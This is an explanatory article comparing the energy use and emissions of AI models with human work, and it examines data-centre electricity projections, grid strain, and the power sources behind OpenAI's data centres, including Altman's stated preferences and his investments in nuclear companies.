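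Someone who doesn't know the capital of Australia has to look it up, usually with a search engine. In *The Thermodynamic Efficiency Inversion*, Duprat (2026) compared the total energy used to look something up with a search engine or a chatbot, including the servers, the network, the user's device and the advertisements that web pages load. For complex questions on a mobile connection, a web search used 4 to 9 times as much energy as a session with a standard chatbot, and at least 1.6 times as much under every combination of assumptions. For simple questions on home Wi-Fi, where the results page already shows the answer, the two used about the same amount. Web searches used less energy than reasoning models and agents.

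### Writing a page

The best-known comparison of this kind covers writing and illustration, and measures carbon emissions instead of energy. In *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024) first estimated the emissions from writing a 250-word page. For ChatGPT, they took an informal online estimate of 0.382 grams per query and added 1.84 grams for training, assuming that OpenAI retrained GPT-3 from scratch every month and answered 10 million queries a day. For the human, they assumed a speed of 300 words an hour, said to be Mark Twain's, and counted an hour's share of the average resident's yearly emissions for each hour of writing. They put those yearly emissions at 15 tonnes in the United States and 1.9 tonnes in India.

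Emissions per page are then about 1,400 grams for an American writer, 180 grams for an Indian writer, 2.2 grams for ChatGPT and 1.6 grams for BLOOM. Tomlinson and colleagues report that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less per page, but their figures per query imply a range of about 80 to 900. For an illustration, they estimated 3.2 hours of human work by dividing a typical price of $200 by a typical hourly rate of $62.50, and found that AI emitted 310 to 2,900 times less.

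Almost all of the human total comes from the writer's car, home, flights and shopping. Tomlinson and colleagues calculated that a 75-watt laptop alone emits 27 grams while its owner writes the page, which is still about 12 times ChatGPT's figure. Using the same method as for the human total, they also calculated that an American who spends a minute writing a prompt and a few seconds waiting causes 30 grams of emissions, but they left this out of their ratios. Including it lowers the American ratio for ChatGPT to 1,400 ÷ (30 + 2.2), or about 43. Adding five minutes of checking would lower it to about 8.

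Three of the four researchers returned to the question later that year and counted fewer uses of energy. In *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models*, Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues (2024) compared the energy a model and a person use to write a 500-word page, which takes a person 100 minutes at Twain's speed. They estimated 19.5 Wh for Meta's Llama-3-70B. For the writer, they counted only household electricity, which comes to 850 Wh for an American, 44 times as much as the model, and 66 Wh for an Indian, 3.4 times as much. They left out the writer's computer, the model's training and the writer's education.

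The table keeps the same 100 minutes and changes only what counts as the writer's energy. Its last column replaces 19.5 Wh with 0.4 Wh, the figure Epoch AI's method gives for a page of this length on a busy commercial service.

| What counts for the writer | Energy for the page | Ratio to 19.5 Wh | Ratio to 0.4 Wh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 33 Wh | 1.7 | 80 |
| Indian household electricity | 66 Wh | 3.4 | 170 |
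| Whole body | 167 Wh | 9 | 420 |
| American household electricity | 850 Wh | 44 | 2,100 |
| All American energy use | 16,800 Wh | 860 | 42,000 |

The model uses less energy in every row, but the ratio varies widely with the method of calculation. Carlos Baquero's essay in Communications of the ACM raises it in another way, by dividing an American's yearly electricity use by the 2,080 hours in a working year, which gives 6 kWh per hour of work. Dividing by all the hours in a year gives 1.4 kWh. The first method counts the electricity used on nights, weekends and holidays as part of the work. By Baquero's figures, the writer's body alone uses about 120 Wh in the hour it takes to write 250 words, still more than 300 times the 0.37 Wh he calculated for an older Llama model writing the same number of words.

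These ratios assume that the page needs no human work once the model has it. Suppose instead that a writer spends 3 minutes on the prompt and 12 minutes checking and correcting the result:

without the model: 100 minutes × 150 W = 250 Wh

with the model: 15 minutes × 150 W + 0.4 Wh ≈ 38 Wh.

The model still saves a lot of energy, but the ratio is now between 6 and 7. The writer and the computer account for 99% of the energy in the second line. Asking for ten drafts would add less than 4 Wh, while another half-hour of corrections would add 75 Wh. For ordinary writing, then, the energy saved depends much more on how much of the writer's time the model saves than on the model's efficiency.

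### Fixing a software fault

Coding agents, however, can use as much energy as the programmer. *Toward Sustainable Agentic AI* (2026) estimated from token counts how much electricity three models used on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults from open-source software. GPT-4.1-mini used 2.3 Wh per task, GPT-5.3-codex 29 Wh and Claude Opus 4.6 42 Wh. The paper's figures for carbon per task and carbon per solved task imply that the models fixed about 25%, 81% and 69% of the faults respectively, so they used about 9, 36 and 61 Wh per successful fix.

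Hausfather's 150 Wh per prompt is higher, perhaps because he gave his agent larger jobs. The worked cases below use both 36 and 150 Wh. The assumed times for a harder fault are two hours for a programmer to fix it alone, or half an hour to describe it to an agent and review the fix. For an easier fault, they are half an hour alone or ten minutes with the agent. The last two columns count only the energy used by the machines.

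| Task | Person alone | Person with model | Computer alone | Computer with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling a known fact | 0.06 Wh | 1.2 Wh | none | 0.6 Wh |
| Writing a 500-word page | 250 Wh | 38 Wh | 83 Wh | 13 Wh |
| Two-hour fault, agent uses 36 Wh | 300 Wh | 111 Wh | 100 Wh | 61 Wh |
| Two-hour fault, agent uses 150 Wh | 300 Wh | 225 Wh | 100 Wh | 175 Wh |
| Half-hour fault, agent uses 36 Wh | 75 Wh | 61 Wh | 25 Wh | 44 Wh |
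| Half-hour fault, agent uses 150 Wh | 75 Wh | 175 Wh | 25 Wh | 158 Wh |

The agent compares well on energy for the long job and badly for the short one, but its energy use is uncertain enough that several of the results could reverse. A programmer waiting for the agent would add 50 Wh every twenty minutes.

A published study of programming reached the opposite result from the studies of writing. *Comparative Analysis of Carbon Footprint in Manual vs. LLM-Assisted Code Development* (Cheung, Kaul and colleagues, 2025) found that solving programming problems with GPT-4 had on average 32.7 times the carbon footprint of solving them by hand (range 19.7 to 43.8). It attributed 11 Wh to each query, including 8.8 Wh for a share of training, but counted only a 4-watt laptop on the human side. At that rate, the laptop would have to run for 2 hours and 45 minutes to use as much energy as one query.

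Both choices raise the ratio of the model's energy use to the human's. Leaving out training, as Altman's test does, would cut the ratio from 32.7 to about 6.5. Adding the programmer's body to the laptop would raise the human side from 4 W to 104 W and cut the ratio to about 1.3. With both changes, the model would use about a quarter of the human's energy, before counting any time the programmer spends with it. Assuming a 4 W laptop would also reverse Tomlinson's machine-only comparison, because the laptop would emit about 1.4 grams while its owner wrote a page, less than the 2.2 grams for ChatGPT. Most laptops in use draw between 4 W and 75 W.

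Simon Couch estimated that a day of heavy agent use takes as much energy as 4,400 typical queries, according to Willison (2026). At 0.3 Wh each, that is about 1.3 kWh, slightly more than the 1.2 kWh that a programmer and a computer use in eight hours. Adding the agents therefore roughly doubles the day's energy use, so the programmer has to do about twice as much work for the energy per task to stay the same. With Bahi's figure of 2.15 kWh for a developer's daily agent use, the programmer would have to do nearly three times as much work.

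### Unequal quality

A break-even time means little if the two answers are not equally good, and a model's answer may fail completely. *SWEnergy* (2025) tested coding agents with small models that run on modest hardware. AutoCodeRover with a small Gemma model from Google used an average of 60 Wh and fixed nothing. Counting energy per successful result, as in the 36 Wh above, accounts for failures that a test detects. Failures that go undetected take more work because someone has to find and repair them later.

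Working code can also waste energy when it runs. *Energy-Efficient Code Generation Using Large Language Models* (2026) reviewed 18 studies, nine of which directly compared code written by models with code written by people. Eight found that the models' code was no more efficient, and the ninth had mixed results. In one study, the best model's programs used 6.37 joules, compared with 5.46 for human ones. With that difference of about 0.9 joules per run, a program would have to run about 750,000 times to cancel the 189 Wh that the lower-energy agent saves on the two-hour fault. A script for one office will never run that many times, but popular software soon will.

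Defenders can reply that people make mistakes too. Ren and colleagues call it an open question whether models are more biased than typical humans. Energy use also can't be compared meaningfully when only one side can do the job. Tomlinson and colleagues thought the AI of the time could not write an original, heavily referenced article on a niche scientific topic, so the energy it would need was "effectively infinite". The same would apply to a person who speaks no Hungarian and has to translate a text into it.

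### People who go on living

When Tomlinson's study first circulated in 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, shared one of its charts. Sasha Luccioni, a climate researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, objected, telling VentureBeat that it makes no sense to attribute a person's total carbon footprint to their profession, or to compare humans with objects at all. Donald Patterson, a co-author of the study, granted that such accounting is hard because "everything's interconnected".

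Ren and colleagues later offered a fuller defence. They argued that a company that employs someone in effect rents part of that person's life, usually 40 hours a week, and pays a salary that supports more than the time spent typing. They think environmental accounts should work the same way, so that companies can't ignore most of what their labour requires.

This is a reasonable way to divide a country's emissions among the things its people produce, but it doesn't show how much a model would save, just as counting the food eaten in childhood doesn't. If a writer gives a page to ChatGPT and spends the freed time in an average way, the 1,400 grams are still emitted and the model adds 2.2 grams. If the writer went for a drive instead, emissions would be higher still. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that what people do with freed time may also harm the environment.

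Some human energy use depends on the job. An employer who needs fewer staff may heat a smaller office, and former employees may stop commuting. Ren and colleagues mention commuting in their defence, but the 850 Wh in their main comparison covers only electricity used at home, not transport or workplaces. Home electricity is the part least likely to fall. The machine-only columns in the table of worked cases are closer to the real saving.

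### Work that nobody would have done

People ask chatbots for many things that no person would otherwise have done. If a user asks for a poem about their cat that they would never have written themselves, the model's 0.3 Wh is all additional energy use. Energy use can also rise when models make writing easier and people write more as a result. In the worked case, a writer who used the model to produce seven pages instead of one would use more energy than before. Baquero warns against using models just to produce more low-quality text, and Tomlinson and colleagues imagine every book, film and school worksheet tailored to one person's tastes. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) projects that AI will raise total emissions unless climate policy becomes stricter.

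The poem and the extra pages are worth something, and doing more with a tool doesn't make it less efficient. Altman claimed only efficiency, so his claim can be true of every answer even if using AI saves no energy overall.

### When the claim holds

Altman's "probably" was justified for the case he described, in which a trained model and a trained person answer the same question, because most questions worth typing into ChatGPT would take a person longer than 12 seconds.

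| Situation | Does the model use less energy? |
|---|---|
| Fact that a person remembers at once | No, once the time spent asking counts |
| Ordinary question that takes a person 12 to 60 seconds | Yes if the whole body counts, no if only the brain does |
| Ordinary question that takes a person more than a minute | Yes |
| Long reasoning question | Yes if a person needs more than about 2.4 minutes (whole body) or 12 minutes (brain) |
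| Page of text that needs light checking | Yes, even if only the machines count |
| Page that takes as long to correct as to write | No |
| Two-hour software fault | Yes with the body included; for machines alone, only at the lower agent estimate |
| Half-hour software fault | Only at the lower agent estimate, and only with the body included |
| Result that nobody can use | No |
| Worker's life and computer use continue unchanged | Possibly less per task, but the model adds to total energy use |
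| Task that nobody would otherwise have done | No, all of the model's energy is additional |

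## Total electricity use and why efficiency per answer does not settle it

Altman himself didn't think that efficiency per answer settled the question of AI's energy use. He told Goenka that the concern was fair "in total", though not per query. Both halves of that statement can be true, because

total energy = number of answers × average energy per answer.

Even if the average answer uses little electricity, total use can become large if the number of answers keeps growing. The average can also rise while every kind of answer becomes more efficient, if people shift to tasks that use more electricity.

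By Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh, ChatGPT's 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025 used about 0.31 TWh a year. The world's data centres used about 485 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). (The IEA is the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy.) ChatGPT's answers would then account for about 0.06% of the total. The IEA does a more generous version of the same sum, with 10 billion queries a day, roughly the number of internet searches worldwide, and 1 Wh for each:

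10 billion × 1 Wh × 365 days ≈ 3.65 TWh a year.

Ten billion queries a day would still use less than 1% of data centres' 485 TWh. Much of the rest has nothing to do with AI, since data centres also run email, video streaming and banking. The IEA's figures imply that AI-focused data centres, the ones with large numbers of specialised chips, used only about 150 TWh in 2025, but the queries would account for only 2.4% of that. The IEA infers that most of the capacity companies are planning must be for other work, such as training, video, agents and business uses that don't appear in public figures. No company that has published a figure per query has published a breakdown of this other work.

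Agents could fill the gap quickly. If each agent prompt uses 150 Wh, as Hausfather estimates, 100 million prompts a day would use 5.5 TWh a year, about 1.5 times as much as the 10 billion ordinary queries.

Garland and Heneghan show that the same multiplication, the energy of a typical query times the number of messages, gives too low a figure for a single institution. They modelled an Australian university with 20,000 students and estimated that answering its AI requests takes 17.3 MWh a year at present, about the energy in the food of one upbringing. The multiplication would give less than a third of that, because the median query uses less energy than the mean and because one message can set off several calls to a model that the user never sees. In their scenario of heavy use in 2030, the university needs 287 MWh a year (range 42 to 831), about 15 times what the multiplication gives.

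### Current totals and projections

The IEA's central projection has data centres using about twice as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025:

| | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres | 485 TWh | 950 TWh |
| AI-focused data centres | about 150 TWh | about 465 TWh |
| Data centres' share of world electricity | 1.5% | about 3% |

On these figures, AI-focused data centres account for about two-thirds of the growth. In November 2026, the agency's annual World Energy Outlook raised the projected 2030 total slightly, to about 1,000 TWh (Kitson 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*).

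Data centres' electricity use rose by 17% in 2025, while world electricity use rose by 3%, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. But data centres account for slightly less than a tenth of the growth in world electricity demand up to 2030. Other causes include electric cars, air conditioners and heat pumps. The IEA puts data centres' share of growth much higher in some countries, at almost half in the United States, more than half in Japan and as much as a fifth in Malaysia. American electricity use is expected to grow by close to 2% a year, more than twice the rate of the past decade, according to the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*.

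The IEA projects electricity demand by estimating the consumption of servers that manufacturers have shipped and expect to ship, rather than by counting queries. This explains why its central projection hardly changed after 2025, although the largest technology companies expected to increase their investment by 75% in 2026. Transformers take two to three years to arrive, gas turbines take about five, and the shortage of memory for AI chips could last until at least late 2027. After 2030 these limits should ease, and the IEA's range of possible totals widens.

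### Whether AI shows a rebound effect

A *rebound effect* is a rise in how much something is used after it becomes cheaper or more efficient per use. The extra use usually cancels only part of the saving. Someone who buys a more efficient car may drive a little further and still buy less petrol. If the extra use cancels more than the whole saving, economists call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. The IEA applies this term to AI, arguing that efficiency makes AI cheaper and more capable, so more people use it.

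AI use has grown faster than efficiency. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If all of that electricity had gone into tasks of fixed difficulty, the number of tasks would have grown at least 15-fold. This is only a rough guide, because some of the electricity went into training. The main AI companies reported three times as many users over about the same period, so heavier use by each person would account for much of the growth.

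The Jevons paradox applies only if efficiency caused the growth, which is harder to show. An agent that processes millions of tokens for one job would have been too expensive for most people at the prices of a few years ago, which is good evidence of some rebound. But models also became much more capable in those years, and people might have paid a higher price for a good programming agent.

While chips are scarce, companies buy every chip they can get and run it as much as they can, so their electricity use depends mainly on how many chips the factories make. A more efficient model then produces more answers from the same chips and saves no electricity. It may increase electricity use later by making the next data centre more profitable to build. The evidence therefore shows that efficiency has not reduced the total, but not that the total would have been lower without it.

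The IEA's High Efficiency Case assumes that efficiency improves faster than in its central projection, while demand for AI follows the same path. Electricity use is lower in that scenario only because the IEA assumes that the faster improvement creates no additional demand.

The 8- to 20-fold cut in energy per query that the Microsoft team thought possible gives a way to test how much efficiency could achieve. Suppose that all prompts are ordinary ones at 0.3 Wh, and that some of them then become agent prompts at 150 Wh. If a fraction *s* of prompts change, the average after an 8-fold improvement is

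(0.3 × (1 − *s*) + 150 × *s*) ÷ 8.

This equals the original 0.3 Wh when *s* is about 1.4%. For a 20-fold improvement, the break-even share is about 3.8%. So if one prompt in 26 became an agent prompt of that size, the largest improvement the team thought possible would save no electricity, even if people sent no more prompts than before. If an agent prompt uses 60 Wh, the bottom of Hausfather's range, the break-even shares rise to about 3.5% and 9.5%.

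This shift matters partly because it removes a natural limit on use. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, an IEA presentation, points out that data centres already use enough electricity to generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year. A rough calculation supports this. An adult who read for sixteen hours a day at 250 words a minute would read 88 million words a year. At 0.3 Wh for 400 words, generating that much text for each of 5.8 billion adults would take about 380 TWh. People's reading time therefore limits how much electricity ordinary chat can use, but it doesn't limit agents, which can keep working while nobody is reading.

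### An estimate based on human workdays

Another way to estimate future demand is to start from the amount of human work that AI might do and calculate the electricity from the price of tokens. An estimate of this kind uses roughly these central values:

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Tokens needed for an eight-hour workday's worth of work | 12 million |
| Price of a million tokens | $1.40 |
| Share of the price that covers the cost of running the model | 60% |
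| Share of that cost that goes on electricity | 12% |
| Price of electricity | $0.06 per kWh |

The electricity for one workday's worth of work is then

12 × $1.40 × 0.6 × 0.12 ÷ $0.06 per kWh ≈ 20 kWh.

Suppose AI did half as much work as the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers do in a year of 250 working days. It would need about 8,750 TWh, 18 times what all data centres used in 2025 and more than a quarter of the world's electricity.

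The number of tokens per workday is the most important assumption and the least certain. Agents doing analysts' work in 2026 seem to have needed about 7 to 30 million tokens, but that work is fairly easy to divide into steps and check. Work that depends on judgment or a lot of background knowledge might take 100 million, which would raise the total about eightfold. Failed attempts add tokens too. A human workday may also be the wrong unit, because a company can run many copies of a model and divide a job among them in ways that no human team would.

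Prices may also be a poor guide to electricity use. Hausfather's estimate for his own agent use comes to about 0.05 kWh per million tokens. At that rate, a workday's worth of tokens takes 0.64 kWh, and the same half of the world's work takes 280 TWh. Vartziotis and colleagues' higher estimate gives about 3 kWh per workday and 1,300 TWh in all. The results differ by a factor of about 30 for the same number of tokens. Large-scale use of AI for work could therefore need less electricity than data centres use now, or many times more.

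### Emissions and the choice of food as a yardstick

Many of Altman's critics care about energy mainly because producing it can cause harm, as in Matteo Wong's complaint about combustion turbines. A coal power station emits about 1,000 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, while wind power causes about 10 grams, mostly from building the turbines. Generating 17 MWh of electricity, the energy in one childhood's food, would therefore emit about 17 tonnes of carbon dioxide if it came from coal and 0.17 tonnes if it came from wind.

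A model could use less energy than a person on every question and still do more damage to the climate, because food energy is a poor measure of that damage. The carbon dioxide that people breathe out comes from plants that recently took it out of the air, so using food energy does not by itself cause a lasting increase in the atmosphere. Producing food does cause emissions, but they depend heavily on what people eat and how farmers produce it.

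The objection is sound and refutes any attempt to dismiss concern about the climate by comparing AI with people, but it doesn't refute Altman's claim, which was only about energy efficiency.

Data centres' emissions depend on where companies build them. According to Kitson's account of the World Energy Outlook, by 2030 natural gas will supply around 60% of the electricity for data centres in the United States, and coal will supply nearly half of the electricity for AI data centres in China. In the European Union, renewable sources are expected to meet around 70% of the demand. Worldwide, data centres' emissions are expected to rise by 70% by 2030 while their electricity use doubles, so the average kilowatt-hour would produce about 15% less emissions. The IEA expected data centres' emissions to reach about 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the electricity sector's total. That is a small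 share of the world's emissions but a large increase at a time when many governments are trying to cut them.

### Local grids and electricity prices

Data centres also strain some places far more than their share of world electricity use suggests. They use 1.5% of the world's electricity, but as much as 20–30% in some of the states and urban areas where they cluster. The IEA found that 19 of the 21 very large AI data centres it examined in the United States were within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people. When complete, each should use as much electricity as 600,000 to 5 million households. Their demand is also unusually uneven because thousands of chips start and stop work together. The server load can swing by more than half of the servers' rated capacity within a second.

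Requests to connect to the grid are larger still. In Texas, large customers, mainly data centres, were asking for over 230 GW by January 2026, up from 63 GW in December 2024. Texas has never used more than 85 GW at once. Alberta in Canada received requests for 16 GW, more than the province's peak demand, and its grid operator imposed a temporary limit of 1.2 GW. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak, according to the IET. Some requests are speculative, and many of the projects will never be built. But grid operators have to decide years ahead which ones to build power lines for.

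Whether data centres raise household electricity bills depends on how much spare capacity the local grid has. Where there is plenty, a large, steady customer spreads the fixed cost of power stations and lines over more electricity, which can lower the price per unit. Where capacity is short, a new data centre can require expensive new equipment and push prices up. Kauf compares changes in electricity demand and real retail prices from 2019 to 2024 across American states, Europe and Asia, and concludes that growing demand doesn't necessarily raise prices. This is useful evidence against a general rule, but the comparison covers electricity demand of every kind and ends before most of the recent AI construction.

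Data centres pose some special risks to other electricity customers. Companies can build them faster than utilities can build power stations and lines, and often ask for a larger connection than they need at first. If a utility builds for the full amount and the servers arrive late or never, somebody has to pay for the unused equipment. The IEA notes that governments and regulators decide who pays, through the prices they allow utilities to charge.

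### Whether AI could reduce emissions elsewhere

Defenders of AI reply that it could save more energy in the rest of the economy than its data centres use. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules a year by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy consumption. That is about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times the electricity the agency expects data centres to use in 2030. Its examples include running factories more efficiently and carrying more electricity over existing power lines.

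The potential saving of 13 exajoules depends on companies overcoming a shortage of digital skills, scattered data and worries about security. Faster economic growth could also offset it. In the same IEA analysis, world energy demand in 2035 could be 1–4% higher than otherwise if AI makes the economy more productive. The possible saving falls within that range, so AI could raise or lower total energy use even before data centres are counted.

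*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It adds AI to DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate, and considers two scenarios. In one, AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and in the other, it starts something like a new industrial revolution.

| In 2100, with weak climate policy | Without AI | Modest AI | Revolutionary AI |
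|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly emissions, billion tonnes of CO₂ | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Added by a larger economy | – | 12.8 | 21.2 |
| Added by computing | – | 9.9 | 40.4 |
| Extra warming | – | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |

The model includes AI's useful applications. Its figures imply that these applications avoid about 8 billion tonnes of emissions a year in the modest case and 12 billion in the revolutionary one, much less than AI adds. To cancel the rest, the applications would have to cut the carbon emitted per unit of economic output by about 28% and 90% respectively. A 90% cut would be like moving the whole world from Pakistan's carbon intensity to Sweden's.

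These results depend heavily on the assumed climate policy. The average carbon price in the model starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5% a year, reaching only about $43 in 2100. With weak policy, climate costs cancel about a fifth of AI's economic gains in the modest case and a quarter in the revolutionary one. With the model's optimal carbon tax, they cancel less than 4% and little more than 1%, respectively. The model has no separate energy sector and assigns AI equipment a higher carbon intensity than other equipment, so it can't represent in detail a future in which data centres run mostly on clean power.

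## Altman's call for nuclear, wind and solar power

In New Delhi, Altman called for data centres to run mostly on clean power. "We need to move towards nuclear or wind and solar very quickly", he said, according to Business Today. He didn't choose between nuclear power and wind and solar, or say who should build the power stations, who should pay for them, or what he meant by "very quickly". He didn't mention natural gas, which supplies some of the electricity at OpenAI's flagship site.

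Some headlines and summaries shortened this to a call for nuclear power, probably because Altman named it first and had been investing in it for a decade. Five months earlier, *Sam Altman's AI empire will devour as much power as New York* (Roytburg, 2025) had described nuclear as the source he openly favoured. Coverage that stayed closer to his words, such as Newser's *Altman*, listed all three sources.

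His earlier statements vary. At Davos in January 2024, he said that AI would need either fusion or far cheaper solar power with storage. Fusion joins light atoms together and has never powered a grid. All of today's nuclear power stations use fission, which splits heavy atoms such as uranium. In April 2025, he called fission "an essential solution" for AI's energy needs. Six months later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asked him what would ease the electricity shortage soonest. Altman answered "Short-term, natural gas", and predicted that fusion and solar would dominate in the long run.

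Altman's answer to Cowen was a forecast and his answer in New Delhi was a recommendation, so he could consistently believe both. Together they mean that the world should move quickly to clean power and that AI companies will burn gas in the meantime.

### Why data centres want firm power

*Firm power* is electricity that is available at any hour, in any weather. Nuclear reactors and gas plants provide it except when they shut down for refuelling or repairs. Solar panels and wind turbines can provide it only with batteries or another power source as backup.

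Data centres value firm power because their equipment costs so much more than their electricity. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, cost about $31.2 billion and has 824 MW of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI. If the whole cost is spread over five years, and electricity costs $0.06 per kWh, then

equipment: $31.2 billion ÷ (5 × 8,760 hours) ≈ $710,000 per hour

electricity: 824,000 kW × $0.06 ≈ $49,000 per hour.

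An hour without power therefore wastes equipment time worth about 14 times as much as the electricity the equipment would have used. Even if firm power cost twice as much as solar power, a company in this position would buy it rather than leave its chips idle every night.

Each data centre doesn't need its own reactor, because a grid combines many sources and supplies customers at night from whichever plants are running. Many technology companies buy as much wind and solar power over a year as their data centres use. These purchases pay for clean generation, but on a windless night the data centres may run mostly on gas.

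### How quickly each source can arrive

Reopening a closed reactor is the quickest way to get nuclear power. Holtec bought the Palisades plant in Michigan in 2022 to dismantle it, then decided to restart it with a federal loan of up to $1.52 billion. American regulators returned the 800 MW plant to operating status in August 2025, but Holtec missed its target of producing power by the end of that year. Constellation said in September 2024 that it would spend $1.6 billion to restart an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, now called the Crane Clean Energy Center. It later moved its target date from 2028 to 2027. Very few other closed American reactors are intact enough to reopen, so restarts can't supply much more.

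Large new reactors take far longer. In 2008, the owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a licence to build two, and they expected to finish them in 2016 and 2017 for about $14 billion. The reactors entered service in July 2023 and April 2024 and cost about $35 billion. Vogtle was an unusually bad case, because American companies had little recent experience of building reactors and the design was new to them. China regularly builds large reactors in five to seven years.

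A *small modular reactor* produces up to about 300 MW, and its designers hope factories can make much of it in standard parts. Ontario Power Generation is building one at Darlington in Canada. It chose the design in December 2021, got its construction licence in April 2025 and plans to finish by the end of 2030. The province approved C$20.9 billion for four such reactors totalling 1,200 MW. At about US$12,500 per kilowatt, the first small reactors look only a little cheaper than Vogtle.

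Solar farms take a year or two to build, but in the United States they often wait longer than that for a grid connection. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical US power project completed in 2023 had requested its grid connection about five years earlier. In Abu Dhabi, the state-owned energy company Masdar announced in January 2025 that it would combine 5.2 GW of solar panels with 19 GWh of batteries to supply 1 GW around the clock from 2027, for about $6 billion.

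Wind farms are also quick to build once they have permits and a power line. Work on SunZia, a 3.5 GW wind project in New Mexico, started in 2023 and was due to finish in 2026. But its developers first proposed its power line to Arizona in 2006.

Gas can be the fastest source of power or one of the slowest, depending on the turbine. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More Than Its* reports waits of up to seven years for combined-cycle turbines, the efficient kind that American grids rely on. Crusoe, the company developing the Abilene site, avoided the wait by buying turbines derived from jet engines. It applied for a permit in August 2024 and received it six days later. The site was burning gas by September 2025.

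| Source | Approximate time from decision to electricity | Example | Building cost per kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, jet-engine turbines | 1 year | Abilene | $1,400, plus fuel |
| Gas, combined-cycle | 5 to 9 years at present | – | – |
| Solar with batteries | 2 to 5 years | Abu Dhabi | $6,000 for round-the-clock supply |
| Wind | 3 to 5 years, longer if it needs a new line | SunZia | $3,100, including the line |
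| Reactor restart | 3 to 4 years | Crane | $1,900 |
| Small modular reactor | 9 years, as planned | Darlington | $12,500 |
| Large new reactor | 15 years in the United States | Vogtle | $16,000 |

The costs are not directly comparable, because a wind farm produces its full power only part of the time and gas plants have ongoing fuel costs. Abu Dhabi is also much sunnier than most places, so the same panels and batteries could not supply as much steady power in Ohio. Even so, the Abu Dhabi project would provide steady power at well under half of Vogtle's cost per kilowatt, in about two and a half years.

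If "very quickly" means before 2030, Altman's call is mostly for solar, wind and batteries. Andrew Chien, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, told Roytburg that the United States could add less than 1 GW of nuclear power by then. At the time of his comment, OpenAI was planning projects of up to 17 GW. Chien's figure may be too low, because Palisades, Crane and Duane Arnold, a closed plant in Iowa that its owner plans to reopen in 2029, would add about 2.2 GW if all three met their schedules. That is still only 13% of 17 GW, and other customers want electricity too.

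A supporter of nuclear power could instead see the long building time as a reason to hurry. Altman said the world needs to "move towards" these sources quickly, and anyone who wants a reactor in 2038 has to start now. But that reactor wouldn't address the concern Altman had just called fair, which is about the electricity that data centres use in the meantime.

### What powers OpenAI's data centres

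Abilene is the first site of Stargate, OpenAI and its partners' programme to build data centres. Its gas plant can produce up to 360.5 MW and was expected to cost as much as $500 million, according to filings reported by DatacenterDynamics. Crusoe ordered ten turbines in December 2024 and 19 more in June 2025. The 29 turbines can produce just over a gigawatt in total, or about 35 MW each, so the first ten have roughly the same capacity as the Abilene plant.

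Accounts differ on how much the site depends on gas. Fortune (2026) reports that Oracle, which runs the site, has called the gas plant a backup and said that the data centre draws mainly on the Texas grid, with its many nearby wind farms. But during a visit in 2025 Altman said "We're burning gas to run this data center", and added that he hoped Stargate would rely on many other sources over time. Epoch AI describes the supply as a mix of on-site gas and grid power, and Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* calls the on-site gas generation large-scale. Altman visited just as the first buildings opened, so the plant may have supplied a larger share of the site's power then than it does now.

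Its size sets a limit. The whole site needs about 1.2 GW, so the gas plant could cover at most 30% of that. If it ran at full power all year and emitted 0.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, it would emit

360.5 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 million tonnes.

If used only as a backup, it would emit a small fraction of this. The rest of the electricity also comes partly from gas. Gas plants supply over two-fifths of the Texas grid's power, and wind and solar supply about a third.

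The developers chose Abilene partly for its gas fields, wind and sun, and they plan to supplement the gas with renewable power and batteries, according to Argus Media. They later dropped a 600 MW expansion that would have needed new substations or another large plant. Developers of an OpenAI site in New Mexico applied in 2025 to power it with their own gas plants. In January 2026, OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy, which builds solar farms and batteries and is developing another Texas site for them.

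OpenAI's actions therefore fit what Altman told Cowen better than what he told Goenka. His answer to Goenka in New Delhi may still have been sincere, because Crusoe chose the turbines when hardly anything else could have arrived within a year. But a gas turbine can run for decades, so gas will be a short-term solution only if the companies later leave their turbines idle most of the time. Altman has not publicly promised that they will.

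### Altman's stakes in Oklo and Helion

According to Fortune (2026), Altman became chairman of the nuclear companies Oklo and Helion in 2015, shortly before he co-founded OpenAI. Oklo designs small fission reactors, and Helion is trying to generate electricity from fusion.

| | Oklo | Helion |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's role | Chairman from 2015 to April 2025 | Chairman from 2015, left the board in March 2026 |
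| His stake | 4.8% in March 2025, about $160 million | About a third, $1.65 billion at the end of 2025 |
| Dealings with OpenAI | Possible partnership, mentioned in 2025 | Agreements in 2024 and March 2026 |
| First power plant | Under construction in Idaho | Under construction in Washington state |

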